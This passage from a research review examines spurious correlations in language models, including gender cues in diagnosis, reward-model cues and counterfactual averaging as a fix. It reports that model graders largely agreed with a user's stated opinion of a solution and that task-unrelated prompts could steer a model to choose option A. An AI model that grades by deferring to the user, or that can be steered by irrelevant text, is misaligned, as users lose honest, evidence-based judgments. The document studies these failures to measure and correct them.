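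The correct answer depended on the clinical evidence, which stayed the same, so whenever the answer changed, at least one of the two was wrong. Some of the changes may reflect general instability rather than an effect of gender. Swapping an unrelated word, such as the day of the week, would show how often this happens. The problem extends beyond small open models. Sakib and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which changing a patient's gender or race affected how GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 37% of cases.

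Without needing anyone to name the cue, their correction method measures the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at successive layers, then strengthens that preference, opposes it or leaves it unchanged, depending on how it develops. The method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which is still high.

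The study tested neither explanation, because it did not measure how well gender and clinical evidence predict each diagnosis in the pretraining text. A later stage of general training could also have created or strengthened the link between gender and diagnosis.

#### Judges and reward models

Language models are also used to grade answers, and a grader that responds to surface wording can reward a bad answer. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They ended each solution with a sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty.

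The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a correct solution gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Without fine-tuning, the models scored 0.948 when the user's opinion usually matched the true label, 0.549 when the two were unrelated, and 0.113 when the opinion usually contradicted the label. They scored 0.619 when the opinion was removed. The models were weak graders, and most of their apparent success when the opinion was usually right came from agreeing with the user.

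The models gave the user's opinion so much weight that they ranked most pairs of solutions in the wrong order when it was misleading. Such an opinion can be relevant, because a user who has checked a solution may know whether it is right. The cue here is a whole sentence. The experiment does not show whether the models learned to follow it in pretraining or in later training on human feedback.

Reward models score responses as people would, and developers use the scores to train other models. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps of their pipeline on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. They found that preference was associated with length, headings, lists and, in the safety questions, apologetic refusals. A reward model could learn these cues from such data, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test one.

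Some of these features may also be part of a good answer. Refusing a dangerous request can be what makes a response better, just as "not" can determine the sentiment of a sentence. An apology before the refusal is easier to call spurious. The pipeline found no significant pattern among 95 candidates in the subset on following precise instructions, which could mean that the subset has no surface cues or that the candidates did not include them.

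### Cues that come from the prompt

A model can pick up a correlation from a few worked examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) recounts that Tang and colleagues described large language models as "lazy learners" in 2023 because the models used spurious correlations in such examples. It also cites work from 2024 that found large models still relied on word overlap, negation, position and style.

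Newer measurements suggest that the problem persists but is easy to measure incorrectly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested Gemma and Llama models on prompts with misleading examples. The models often answered every example before the actual question, so a program that read only the first line recorded the answer to the first example as the answer to the question.

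After the researchers corrected this, Gemma's average score for following cues fell from 0.596 to 0.546. For one cue on Llama, the score was 0.065 when they counted such lists as no answer and 0.539 when they dropped the lists that never reached the question. A small difference between two models or training methods could therefore come from the scoring rule.

Neither ERM nor simplicity bias applies directly to prompt examples. ERM adjusts a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. Simplicity bias has a closer counterpart, since researchers can write examples that fit two features equally well and see which one the model follows. If it prefers one, they would still need to explain that preference by how earlier training taught the model to use examples.

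#### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Instructions can affect answers even when they contain no examples and do not mention the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for such instructions for four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A language model first wrote 24 prompts about matters such as tone, ritual or persona. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task or solving problems. The five prompts with the best accuracy on training questions then served as examples for 24 new ones. The researchers repeated this step three times, then made their final choice using separate validation questions.

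The table compares average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The first column gives the accuracy of the best of seven standard prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes prompts for a given task.

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
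| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The comparison with the standard prompts is uneven because, unlike the unrelated prompts, they were not selected for each benchmark using labelled questions. The comparison with PromptWizard is fairer. The unrelated prompts did clearly better than PromptWizard's on the largest model and about as well on OLMo.

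Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that made models choose option A. On a set of difficult science questions, the largest model did so 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. But the generator was told to use themes of being first, so these prompts were more closely related to their goal than the others. The method failed on some numerical goals. A direct instruction made the largest model give a prime number for 65.7% of arithmetic problems, while the best unrelated prompt did so for only 15.4%.

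Meaningless strings raised accuracy on the science questions about as well as readable prompts did, but they were worse at steering the largest model to option A, which it chose at a reduced rate of 56.7%. Most prompts transferred poorly. For example, prompts found for OLMo on medical questions gave the smallest Qwen model only 0.1% accuracy on arithmetic problems. These prompts may have led it to answer with a letter, as the medical questions require, so the search may partly be selecting prompts that produce a suitable answer format.

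Unlike token cues, these prompts have no known link to correct answers or to option A in the models' training data. The search selected them only because they changed the output. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant text can steer a 27-billion-parameter model, but it tests neither the simplicity-bias nor the invariance explanation.

### Averaging over edited texts

Users often cannot retrain a model, but they can edit its input. Matton and colleagues propose making one version of a text for each value of a known cue, such as a man's and a woman's version of a biography, and averaging the model's predictions across the versions. The average is counterfactually invariant, meaning it does not depend on the cue in the original text, if its weights do not depend on that cue either.

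Let c be the content of the text that bears on the label, xₛ the version with cue value s, and m(xₛ) the model's probability for label 1. The combined prediction is

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,m(x_s)$$

Matton and colleagues assume that the label produces the content, and that the cue and the content are independent given the label. They also assume that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so m(xₛ) = P(Y = 1 | c, s). They prove that the best weights are then

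$$w_s^*(x)=P_{\text{train}}(s\mid c)$$

The proof uses the law of total probability. Averaging P(Y = 1 | c, s) over the cue values s, weighted by how often each appeared with the content c in training, gives P(Y = 1 | c), the best prediction from the content alone.

#### Why the best weights can stay unknown

Since these weights depend on the training data, Matton and colleagues conclude that the trained model and unlabelled test texts do not generally reveal them. They do not prove this last step separately, but an example with invented numbers confirms it. Suppose a model must distinguish paralegals from attorneys, and gender is the cue. Two different training sets can produce exactly the same model:

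| | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Women among paralegals | 80% | 67% |
| Women among attorneys | 20% | 11% |
| Model's probability of "paralegal", woman's version | 92% | 92% |
| Model's probability of "paralegal", man's version | 43% | 43% |
| Best weight on the woman's version | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Best prediction from the content alone | 75% | 67% |

The last four rows are for a single biography. In the first set, the woman's version multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 80/20 = 4, so the content alone must give odds of 3:1 for the model to give 12:1. In the second set, the factor is 6 and the content gives odds of 2:1. The same calculation works for the man's version and for every other biography, so we cannot tell the two sets apart by querying the model.

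Unlabelled test texts do not help a user tell the two training sets apart, because both sets can contain the same mix of job descriptions. The genders in the test texts do not help either, since the link between gender and occupation may have changed. However, the second training set contains fewer paralegals, so a user who knew the class proportions in training could distinguish the two.

#### Practical weights and their results

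One workaround is to give every version equal weight. Under the same assumptions, this keeps the texts in the best possible order, although the probabilities may be wrong. Another workaround is to weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. These weights are the best possible if the model has also learned the distribution of the training texts and the edits introduce no other differences in probability. A selection procedure tests for signs that these conditions fail and uses equal weights if it finds any.

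Matton and colleagues fine-tuned the same six models on mathematics grading and on biographies of attorneys and paralegals, with a cue that was strongly associated with the label. They reversed the association at test. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the label. The table gives average AUROC:

| Task | Trained to predict | No correction | Equal weights | Weights from the model | Selection procedure | Training without the correlation |
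|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whole text | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | Whole text | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The weights from the model worked better than equal weights only after the model had learned to predict the whole text, in line with the theory. On occupations, the selection procedure did about as well as training on data without the correlation.

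On mathematics, the ranking of solutions improved much more than the final decisions. When the three versions were weighted equally, models trained only on the label were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for models trained without the correlation. Much of this is due to the design of the training data, in which a statement of uncertainty was as strong a sign of a correct solution as a statement that the solution was correct. Two of the three versions therefore pushed the prediction towards "correct". Under the paper's assumptions, the equally weighted average falls below 50% only if the solution's chance of being correct, judged by its content, is below about 13%.

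The fine-tuning results also help to separate reliance on cues that models learn in fine-tuning from reliance they already had. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.762 on occupations when gender was misleading and 0.814 when it was helpful, so they relied on it only a little. Fine-tuning on the correlated data lowered the score with misleading gender to 0.271 or 0.378. The tendency to follow a user's opinion, by contrast, was already strong before fine-tuning.

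The gender cue matched the label in 95% of the training biographies, and models trained without the correlation were correct on about 86% of test biographies. Both explanations therefore predict that fine-tuned models will rely on gender, so the experiment is not evidence for one over the other.

Averaging lowers performance when the cue remains useful. On mathematics problems where the user's opinion still fitted the label, the uncorrected models trained on the whole text scored 0.961, while the selection procedure stayed at 0.725. Someone must also identify the cue and list its values. For the biographies, a capable language model had to rewrite every reference to gender without changing anything else.
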